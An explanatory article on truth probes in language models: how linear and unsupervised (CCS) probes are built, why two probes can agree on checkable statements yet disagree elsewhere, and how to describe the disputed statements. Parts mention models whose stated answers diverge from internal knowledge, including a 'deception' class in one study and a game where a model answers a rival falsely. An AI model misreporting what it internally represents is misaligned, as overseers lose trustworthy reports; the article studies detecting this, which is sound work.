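# Describing in Words Where Two Truth Probes Disagree

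## What are truth probes, and why might two of them disagree?

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and predicts whether a statement is true. Researchers build them because a model's text is a poor guide to the information inside it. A model can repeat a popular misconception, or answer as a character, while its internal state distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

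One model can support many probes. Several of them may be right about every statement people can check but give opposite answers about statements nobody can check, which are usually the ones people want a probe for. There is no answer key for those statements to show which probe is right. One possible approach is to have a language model describe in plain words what the disputed statements have in common, and let people judge that description.

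### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

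To train a probe from labels, a researcher needs statements whose truth people already know. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", along with false ones. They fed each statement to the model and recorded the activation at the final token. In these models a token's activation draws only on the text up to that point, so the last token is the one that can reflect the whole statement. Then, separately for each layer, they fitted a linear probe:

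$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation over the training statements, and *w* holds one weight for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers. The product *w* · (*h* − *μ*) is the probe's score, which *σ* converts to a probability. A positive score means a probability above one half, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts *w* so that true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0, as far as the data allow.

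The vector *w* is the probe direction, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) checks logistic regression against a cruder method that uses the same labels. This method finds a direction by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones, and places the boundary between "true" and "false" midway between the two averages. The two methods generally give different directions, even from identical training data.

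In early work, probes trained on one topic often worked on others, which raised hopes that a model has a single truth direction and that any sensible training method would find something close to it. Later work suggests this is only partly true. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts become almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic do so in much later layers. They also found that just instructing the model to assess correctness changes the geometry of the probes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions separating correct from incorrect answers on different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other. Slightly different choices of training statements, layer or prompt can therefore produce quite different classifiers that could all reasonably be called truth probes.

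### Finding a truth direction without labels

Labels come from people, which limits the statements a researcher can train on. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and instead relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts from yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one text in this contrast pair is true, though the method has no information about which. The two activations differ in an uninteresting way as well, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove most of that difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same on the "No" side.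 They then fitted a linear probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where *p*⁺ is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" text.

The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text meets this condition, but its second term, the confidence term, is 0.25, because that term is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. A probe that outputs 0 for both texts has a confidence term of zero, but its consistency term is 1. The total is zero only if the probe gives one text of each pair a 1 and the other a 0.

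Swapping every 1 and 0 in a perfect solution leaves the loss at zero, so CCS sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the groups and kept the more accurate one.

CCS worked surprisingly well for a method that uses no labels, and the results started a small field. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed about the same.

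It was less clear how much of the success came from the logic of negation. In the same paper, a simpler method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the pairs differ most reached 70.1%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, pointed out that the right comparison is an untrained, random probe. Such a probe can score well above 50% because the evaluation tries both ways of naming its two outputs "true" and "false" and keeps the better score. On some easy datasets, random probes averaged 75%. Roger also found that the loss on new data was sometimes above 0.2, the value a probe gets by outputting 0.4 for every text. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95%, as in the settings where random probes did best, still cuts the errors to a fifth. That seems right, but it doesn't show what the trained probe is detecting.

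### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. One such property is whether a question has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose a probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* for the "No" text. The consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]², which is zero. The confidence term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always zero. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by answering "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "No" to the rest.

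As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem shows only that such a probe exists as a mathematical function. A linear probe may be unable to express that function, depending on what the activations contain, and even if it can, training may not find it, so we shouldn't expect CCS to discover letter counts. But the theorem does remove the original argument for trusting CCS, which was that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. Farquhar and colleagues argue that when many properties satisfy the loss equally well, training finds whichever is most prominent in the activations. In their experiments, this was sometimes the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

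### A few truth-like features, or very many?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, had expected part of this problem. Burns worried that a future model that knows things no human knows would represent at least two things that behave like truth, including what is actually the case and what a human would say is the case. CCS might find either one. Burns thought the problem was solvable, based on three hypotheses.

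The first hypothesis is that a model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. Whether a statement is true is useful for predicting text, and so is whether people would believe it, but whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it is rarely useful enough to compute. The second hypothesis is that researchers can enumerate these features, for instance by running something like CCS, then searching for another low-loss solution uncorrelated with the first, and repeating until they find nothing new. The third is that one of the features they find is the truth itself. Picking it out then takes very little information. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit, so three bits are enough to choose among eight candidates and ten bits among 1,024. Burns expected to need between one and three bits and sketched some tests that might supply them.

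This picture is attractive because it reduces the open-ended problem of finding the truth somewhere in 4,096 dimensions to choosing from a short list, but it depends heavily on the list being short.

Farquhar and colleagues think the list is long. Language models learn to predict text from the whole internet, which is easier if they represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and superstitions, and of many famous people. Each of these worldviews is roughly self-consistent. An astrologer who accepts a claim rejects its negation, just as an astronomer does, so adding more logical conditions to the loss would not rule out the astrologer's beliefs. But Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changes what it says but barely changes its truth-probe scores. This suggests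 that the model has a representation of truth that persists during role-play, though it could still represent the character's opinions as a separate feature.

Roger tried to count the good candidate directions by running CCS twenty times, each time forcing the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. With a question-answering model called UnifiedQA and a probe trained on all datasets together, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Roger concluded that there were at least twenty good candidates. Mixtures of good directions are often good too, and each of the twenty can be in or out of a mixture, so choosing among the mixtures would take at least 20 bits, which corresponds to about a million options.

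Burns did not accept the count, arguing that what matters is how many candidates make different predictions. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many planes pass between them, and all those planes sort the statements the same way. In a toy case from the same discussion, every true statement is at the point (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, ..., −1). Each coordinate axis then classifies the statements perfectly, so the axes never disagree even though they are all at right angles to each other.

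Burns is right on this point, but the experiment also cannot show that the candidates are equivalent. Two probes that answer yes-or-no questions can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The first two probes in Roger's experiment have error rates of 8% and 9%, so they can disagree on at most 17% of the test questions, whatever they are tracking. Because high accuracy on a benchmark forces agreement on that benchmark, we have to compare two candidates on other statements to find out whether they are functionally different.

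### Where the labels run out

Those other statements are hard to label for several reasons. Some are impossible or too expensive for people to check, such as a claim about the outcome of an action nobody has taken. People systematically mislabel others, which is worse, because a probe trained on those labels may learn to reproduce the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues add that if the aim is to recover what the model knows, rather than what people know, there is currently no well-defined way to establish the correct label.

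The two features that worried Burns, "true" and "people would judge it true", have the same value on any statement that people judge correctly. A training set of such statements has the same labels under either reading, so adding more of them cannot distinguish the two features. A held-out test set drawn from the same source cannot distinguish them either.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this situation perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a small game. A model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In prompts from an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are identical. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted to ally prompts under the system prompt used in the test and one carried over from a different system prompt. Both classified new ally prompts with 100%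 accuracy, but on the same set of rival prompts they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0.080 means the order is almost entirely backwards.

Jayabahu could tell which probe was right because the secret bit is stated in the game. Without it, there would be only two probes with perfect records and opposite answers. Adding labelled rival prompts to the training data fixes this in the game, but someone who can't check the statements wouldn't have those labels.

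Evidence is mixed on whether probes generalise well enough to make the worst case rare. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that probes on middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalised well from easy examples to hard ones. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy, because their datasets often contained no feature more prominent to the model than truth. They built datasets with such a feature, for example political statements whose leaning stands out more than their accuracy, and others with imbalanced training sets or with questions that have no definite answer. No method they tried, including CCS, did reliably well on any of these challenges.

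They also tested something close to Burns's idea of collecting many candidates. They combined 128 or 256 probes into one weighted score, basing the weights either on agreement among the probes or on each probe's accuracy on an easy, labelled dataset. This helped in places but did not fix the problem. Weighting by easy accuracy would fall short because candidates that are equally good on the easy statements get equal weight. Canavan and colleagues warn that when labels are missing, this kind of failure can go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

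### Judging the pattern instead of the item

When two probes disagree, the list of statements they disagree about is still useful. We can make this list without labels by running both probes and comparing their outputs.

People may be able to judge a property shared by the disputed statements even when they cannot judge any single one of them. Suppose two probes agree about geography and arithmetic but disagree on several hundred claims about untested chemical compounds. A reader cannot tell whether a given compound binds to a given receptor. Suppose also that nearly all the statements the first probe classifies as true and the second as false deny that some effect exists, such as "this compound does not bind" or "that one does not slow growth". Anyone can recognise a denial without knowing chemistry. The pattern could mean that the second probe scores statements lower for being phrased negatively,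 which would be a reason to distrust it. It could also have an innocent explanation, since most untested compounds probably have no effect and a good probe would then favour denials. The description does not settle which probe to trust, but it gives people a question about which they may have sensible opinions.

In Burns's scheme, a human judgement of this kind could supply one of the missing bits. The number of truth-like features, which is disputed, then determines how much work people must do. If each comparison lets them discard one candidate, eight candidates take seven comparisons and 1,024 take 1,023.

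As of December 2026, no published work seems to have carried out the whole procedure on two truth probes: finding the statements they disagree on, describing in words what distinguishes those statements, testing the description, and using it to decide which probe to trust. Jayabahu's study comes closest. Its two probes have perfect records but disagree sharply, and the explanation comes from the design of the game rather than from examining the disputed cases. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) does something similar with two language models, instead of truth probes, that label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a search. It isolates the documents the models label differently, analyzes their vocabulary and meaning, and finds structured differences in what each model marks as relevant.

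## How is a disagreement between two probes turned into sets of text to compare?

In an invented example, a laboratory has 10,000 technical claims that no reader can check, some about drugs and the rest about materials, such as "this coating does not slow corrosion in salt water". It runs two linear probes on the same activations. Probe A was trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", while Probe B was also trained on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Spain". Each probe makes no errors on easy held-out statements like those it was trained on, but the two give opposite answers on 640 of the technical claims.

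To describe those 640 claims, we need something to compare them with. If 38% of them deny that something has an effect, we can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how common such denials are among other claims.

### Four cells and three contrasts

Two yes-or-no probes sort every text into one of four cells:

| | B: true | B: false |
|---|---|---|
| **A: true** | 4,680 | 320 |
| **A: false** | 320 | 4,680 |

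The 640 claims with opposite answers are the disagreement set, and each of its two cells is called a half. The other 9,360 claims are the agreement set. The halves are the same size here because each probe classifies exactly 5,000 claims as true. If A classified 100 more claims as true than B, the half where A's answer is "true" would have 100 more claims than the other.

One useful contrast is disagreement against agreement, which shows where the probes part, meaning what kinds of claim they tend to split on. Another is half against half, which shows how they part: among the disputed claims, what goes with A answering "true" and B "false" instead of the reverse. A property can be obvious in one contrast and nearly invisible in the other. Suppose the example has these percentages:

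| Property of the claim | A true, B false | A false, B true | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is about a drug | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Denies that an effect exists | 70% | 5% | 20% |

Drugs appear in 90% of the disagreement set and 25% of the agreement set, but equally often in both halves of the disagreement set. Denials appear in 70% of one half and 5% of the other. Comparing the whole disagreement set with the agreement set shows a much smaller difference in denials, 37.5% against 20%.

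A different fault in probe A would reverse this. Suppose A's answers were backwards on every negated claim, while B's were right. One half would then contain the true denials and the other the false ones. Denials would stand out against the agreement set, but the two halves would differ only in whether the denials were true, which readers can't check. So the disagreement may be meaningful even if nobody can find a description that separates the halves.

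The remaining contrast is either of these two with topic and length matched, so that we can look for differences that topic and length don't explain. In the example, suppose that 35% of the drug claims in the agreement set are denials, but only 15% of the materials claims are. The disagreement set is mostly about drugs, so we would expect it to contain more denials regardless of the probes. If we draw a comparison group from the agreement set with the same mix of nine drug claims to one materials claim, 33% of that group are denials. The gap between disagreement and agreement then shrinks from 17.5 percentage points to 4.5. The 65-point gap between the halves doesn't change, because both halves already have the same mix of topics.

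The sets should also be matched for length, since a phrase like "does not" makes a sentence longer, and a description such as "uses longer sentences" might be a side effect of the denials. But matching can hide a real difference between the probes. If probe A gives long sentences higher scores, for example, a length-matched comparison won't show it, so it is safer to run each contrast both with and without matching.

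### What the difference direction separates

The cells use only the sign of each probe's score. To see how they relate to the probe directions, put the two scores on a common scale. For a claim with activation *h*, let

$$a = \frac{w_A \cdot (h-\mu)}{s_A}, \qquad b = \frac{w_B \cdot (h-\mu)}{s_B}$$

where *μ* is the average activation over the 10,000 claims, and *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the standard deviations of the two raw scores. Both *a* and *b* then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For now, each probe's threshold is at zero, so a positive score means "true".

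The probes disagree when *a* and *b* have opposite signs, which is the same as their product being negative. Expanding the squares gives an identity for the product:

$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

The right-hand side is negative, meaning the probes disagree about a claim, exactly when |*a* − *b*| is larger than |*a* + *b*|. The sign of *a* − *b* then determines which half of the disagreement set the claim belongs to. It is positive when A's answer is "true" and B's is "false", and negative in the reverse case.

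The difference *a* − *b* is also a linear score, equal to *d* · (*h* − *μ*), where *d* = *w*<sub>A</sub>/*s*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>/*s*<sub>B</sub> is the difference direction. It separates the two halves perfectly, but it does not pick out the disagreement set. The probes disagree about a claim with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = −0.1, where the difference is only 0.2. Both confidently classify a claim with *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 1.9 as true, even though the difference is larger, at 0.6. To tell these cases apart, we also need the sum *a* + *b*.

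This matters if someone collects example texts by taking the claims that score highest on the difference direction. Suppose the two probes' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.98, which fits the 640 disagreements. The probes would then disagree on only about 18% of the 320 claims with the largest *a* − *b*. A would score the rest higher than B does, but both probes would put them on the same side of the threshold. Those claims may still be informative about how the probes differ.

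The choice of scale also affects the difference direction. Logistic regression can give one probe much larger weights than another for reasons largely unrelated to the direction it found, such as how strongly training penalises large weights. If A's raw scores were ten times as large as B's, the unscaled difference would be almost the same as A's score alone. Its sign would still sort the disputed claims into the right halves, but its direction would mostly reflect A rather than what distinguishes A from B.

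### How many disagreements to expect

The usual measure of how similar two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For probes it can be badly misleading. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a version that weights each direction in activation space by how much the data vary along it:

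$$\rho = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each of their numbers varies and how much each pair varies together. The paper's name for the measure is Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores, so we can compute it without labels by running both probes on the claims and correlating their scores.

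The weighting matters because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues studied 8,192-dimensional activations whose variation was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The weights a probe puts on the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but the plain cosine counts them the same as any other weights.

A three-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the data has a standard deviation of 5 along the first axis and 0.1 along the other two, with the axes uncorrelated, and the probe directions are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their plain cosine is 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. But the first axis accounts for almost all the variation in both scores, so the correlation between the scores is 0.996. The right angles between Roger's twenty CCS directions were also measured with the plain cosine.

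The weighted cosine has predicted well how a probe trained on one kind of statement will perform on another. It explained 98% of the variation in performance (R² = 0.98), while the plain cosine explained 56%. These predictions compare the probe with a second one trained on labelled statements of the new kind, so they are evidence that the weighted cosine captures something real about probes, but they don't directly test how often two probes disagree.

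To get from the correlation to a disagreement rate, we need an assumption about the scores. Suppose *a* and *b* are jointly Gaussian, meaning that a plot of the claims by their two scores is an elliptical cloud with bell-shaped density in every direction. Then *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* are independent, with variances 2(1 + *ρ*) and 2(1 − *ρ*). Dividing each by its standard deviation turns the ellipse into a round cloud. The condition |*a* − *b*| > |*a* + *b*| cuts two opposite wedges out of this cloud, and the share of the circle inside them is

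$$P(\text{disagree}) = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

with the angle in radians. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) uses the same result for linear classifiers in general. Uncorrelated scores give 50%, as we would expect from two unrelated coin tosses. For *ρ* = 0.9 the angle is 0.451 and the rate is 14%. For *ρ* = 0.98 the angle is 0.200 and the rate is 6.4%, which is where the 640 claims in the example come from.

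These disagreement rates are higher than many people would guess from such high correlations. Near *ρ* = 1, halving the rate requires cutting 1 − *ρ* to a quarter of its value. For example, lowering the rate from 6.4% to 3.2% requires raising the correlation from 0.98 to 0.995.

At such high correlations, the disputed claims are also mostly borderline. When two scores have opposite signs, each is closer to zero than to the other score. With *ρ* = 0.98, the difference *a* − *b* has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and in about 95% of disagreements the two scores are less than half a standard deviation apart, so both are close to zero. A description of how disputed claims differ from agreed ones may therefore just describe claims that are hard for either probe to classify. Drawing the comparison group from agreed claims with similarly small scores addresses this by matching on confidence as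 well.

The formula assumes that each threshold is at the mean score and that the scores are jointly Gaussian over the whole set of claims. The second assumption is more doubtful. In a follow-up study, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) checked the shape of probe scores separately for each class, such as true statements and false statements. Most were fairly close to a bell curve. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness and is 0 for a bell curve, was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was within ±1 of the bell-curve value in 79%.

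If a probe separates true statements from false ones well, its scores form two humps rather than a single bell curve. Few claims fall between the humps, and claims near the threshold are the ones most likely to cause disagreements. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) gives the agreement rate for this two-hump case, which depends on each classifier's accuracy and on the correlation of their scores within each class.

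Suppose half the statements are true, both probes are 95% accurate, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The probes then disagree on 3.6% of statements, according to the formula from Baek and colleagues. The simpler arccos formula uses the correlation over the whole set, which is 0.973, and gives 7.4%, about twice the correct figure. On claims that are hard for the model as well as for people, the scores for true and false statements may overlap so much that the simpler formula is close. Its result is a rough expectation to compare with the actual count.

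### Disagreements with no content

Some disagreements have nothing to do with what the claims are about. The simplest cause is a misplaced threshold. Suppose A and B have the same direction, and so rank all 10,000 claims in the same order, but B's threshold is at the mean score and A's is 0.16 standard deviations lower. They then disagree about every claim that scores between the two thresholds. If the scores are Gaussian, that is again 6.4% of the claims, or 640 disagreements.

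This could easily happen in practice. A probe's threshold comes from its training statements. If technical prose has a different average activation from sentences about Paris, all of the probe's scores on technical prose shift up or down together, possibly by a different amount for each probe.

Very unequal halves can be a sign that the probes have different thresholds. When only the thresholds differ, all 640 claims fall into one half, because the probe with the lower threshold classifies every disputed claim as true. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* proves that a gap between thresholds sets a minimum disagreement rate, however similar the directions are. Centring both scores on the new claims, as in the definitions of *a* and *b*, removes the gap. It also makes each probe classify roughly half the claims as true, which is wrong if most of them are false.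 This matters less for comparing the probes than for getting correct answers, because centring treats both probes the same way.

Poor calibration can make probes appear to disagree when people compare probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A raw score of 1 becomes a probability of 0.73. If another probe has the same direction but weights three times as large, it gives the same claim a score of 3, which becomes a probability of 0.95. A list of claims where the probes differ by more than 0.2 would include this one, although both probes put every claim on the same side of the threshold and rank the claims identically.

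The effect of chance in training is harder to remove. Two probes trained on different random samples of the same kind of statement end up with slightly different directions, which can produce hundreds of disagreements, as the formula shows. We can measure this effect by retraining probe A on a fresh sample and comparing it with the original. If the two versions of A disagree about 500 of the claims, a count of 640 between A and B is only weak evidence of a real difference. With several versions of each probe, we could keep only the claims on which the versions of A consistently disagree with the versions of B.

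A filter that takes less work is to keep only claims whose two scores fall on opposite sides of the zero threshold, each at least 0.1 standard deviations away. Under the Gaussian model, about 130 of the 640 claims would remain. These disagreements are less likely to be accidental, but the smaller sample makes it harder to notice properties that aren't very common among the claims.

### Earlier searches for subgroups in tables

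Researchers described where classifiers disagree on tabular data before language models could help. *Controversy Rules* (Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy, 2018) looks for groups of rows that fit a short description, such as "male, first or second class", and on which a set of classifiers disagrees unusually often. This is a form of subgroup discovery, the search for describable parts of a dataset that behave differently from the whole.

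Their program builds descriptions from conditions on the columns. It starts with single conditions, keeps the 25 best, tries adding another condition to each, and stops at three conditions. It ignores descriptions that match fewer than 4% of the rows.

Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues ranked the groups by entropy, a measure of how mixed a list of answers is. They computed the entropy of the classifiers' answers for each row, then averaged it over the group. With two yes-or-no probes, the entropy is 1 for a claim they disagree about and 0 for any other, so the average is the disagreement rate. In the running example, that rate is 0.064 for all the claims and about 0.20 for the claims about drugs.

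The probes agree on about 80% of the claims about drugs, even though 90% of the disputed claims are about drugs. A property can therefore be common among disputed claims without being a good predictor of disagreement.

Another of their measures, for consistent disagreement, is the average row entropy minus the average entropy of each classifier's own answers within the group. In the example, the whole disagreement set scores 0, because every row is split, which adds 1, but each probe's answers are half "true" and half "false", which subtracts 1. Either half alone scores 1, because every row is split and each probe always gives the same answer. The plain row measure therefore corresponds to comparing disagreement with agreement, while the consistency measure is higher for groups that come mostly from one half.

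The program produced readable results on the Titanic passenger list, where five classifiers predicted who survived. The group with the most mixed predictions was the 52 men in first or second class who had boarded at Cherbourg, with an average row entropy of 0.842 against 0.294 for all 891 passengers. One classifier, naive Bayes, mostly predicted that these men had survived, and for many of them it was in the minority. This group also ranked first on the consistency measure.

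The consistency measure can also favor groups that contain no disagreements. On a dataset about balancing scales, all five classifiers agreed completely in the groups it ranked highest. Such a group scores 0, which is higher than the whole dataset's score of −0.942. Checking that the top group contains disagreements would catch this problem.

In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) labelled each row of data by whether two models agreed on it, trained a decision tree to predict that label, and turned the branches that predicted disagreement into rules. They trained the first model on the earlier part of a dataset and the second on the whole dataset, after altering the later part in a known way.

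In an artificial loan dataset, they added a fixed amount to the applicants' ages, salaries and education levels. One of the resulting rules picked out 182 applicants with high salaries, little education and ages above 109. A reader can tell that something is wrong with these records without knowing which applicants should get a loan.

Rida and colleagues also tested an alteration with no such pattern. On a dataset called ELEC2, after a fixed shift, the models disagreed on 86% of the rows the rules picked out, and the rules found 84% of all disagreements. When the researchers added random noise instead, both figures fell to 39%, although the tree's overall accuracy was still 93%. Disagreements were rare in the noise condition, so a tree could be accurate by predicting agreement nearly everywhere. That rarity may also explain part of the fall, since rare cases are harder to pick out. Still,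 the result suggests that a tree's failure to predict disagreements on new rows is one sign that those disagreements have little content that words can describe.

These methods need columns to search. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) argues that finding the areas of disagreement is already hard when a table has many columns and the models are complex, and proposes explaining disagreements around one prediction at a time. The 10,000 technical claims are sentences without any columns. Someone would first have to decide which properties to record for each claim, and would include "denies that an effect exists" only if they had already thought of it.

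## What have disagreements between truth probes turned out to be about?

Researchers have explained several disagreements between truth probes, and most of the explanations have the same form. Two properties that occur together in a probe's training statements occur separately in its test statements. For example, in a training set of simple sentences about geography, every true sentence pairs a city with its own country. "Paris is not in Australia" is also true, but it pairs a city with a country it isn't in.

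Most of these studies use AUROC, the same score as in the secret-bit game, to measure how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. A score of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0.5 means it is no better than guessing, and 0 means it is completely backwards.

### Early cases

In one of the earliest examples, Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. Each prompt began with examples in which a character called Alice answered similar questions. Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and she said her wrong answers were due to her dislike of capitalism.

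The probes did well on texts about animals, films and other topics. On texts about companies, almost half predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, while the rest mostly predicted the right one. Two probes from different groups agree on most other texts but give opposite answers about companies, so their disagreement can be described in one line as "the text is about a company".

In a cruder experiment, the same researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. The probes were supposed to sort the reviews into positive and negative, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by their last word.

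Suppose one of these last-word probes answers "positive" for "Banana" and "negative" for "Shed", and we compare it with a probe that correctly sorts reviews by sentiment. They disagree about positive reviews ending in "Shed" and negative reviews ending in "Banana". These two groups differ completely in both sentiment and last word. Both descriptions are correct, but each describes what a different probe tracks. We can tell which description fits which probe by looking at all the reviews, including those the probes agree about, because one probe's answers always match the sentiment and the other's always match the last word.

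A description can also fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. In a third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review, again at random. Each text then ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", as CCS requires. The probes seemed to learn to predict Alice's opinion, but the researchers point out that a probe that only detects whether the two sentences contain the same sentiment word would produce the same results. New texts could distinguish the two explanations, for example by giving Alice's opinion as "Alice loved it".

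Around the same time, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied disagreements between a probe and the answers the model itself gives. Earlier researchers had found that probes were slightly more accurate, and some had concluded that models "lie". Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three classes:

- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe is unsure.
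- **Deception:** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers kept this name from earlier work and do not claim that the model intends anything.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. On two of the sets, confident contradictions were rare, and in most disagreements either the model's answer or the probe's was uncertain. The exception was CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, on which GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. A fair number of cases on CREAK fell in the deception class, but the probe also made many errors.

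This classification is based on confidence, so it does not identify what the disputed questions have in common. It does show that real data contain borderline disagreements, which may have no shared subject to describe. Heterogeneity is more promising, because there must be some difference between the questions the model answers better and those the probe answers better. Liu and colleagues found that, on a set of science exam questions, a weighted average of GPT-J's answers and the probe's raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. They did not describe in words which questions each source answered better.

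### Negation

The negation problem is the best understood of the known cases. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

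Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed an explanation for this kind of failure in 2024. In their account, the activation for a statement is roughly

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where *μ* is the average activation for statements of that kind, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *t*<sub>G</sub> is the general truth direction, which separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The vector *t*<sub>P</sub> is the polarity direction. Its multiplier *τp* is positive for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. For sentences like these, it amounts to a signal that the city and the country belong together.

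A probe that trains only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two signals, because *p* is always 1. The average true statement differs from the average false one by 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>), so suppose the probe direction is *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>. On negated statements the true-false difference is 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>). The probe's average score for true negations minus its average score for false ones is then

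$$2\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\,\big(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\big)$$

This is negative whenever the polarity vector is the longer of the two, and the probe then gets negations backwards.

The measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this account. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. The two were equal at about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The formula assumes a probe that subtracts one average from the other, but they used logistic regression, so the formula explains the pattern better than it predicts exact scores.

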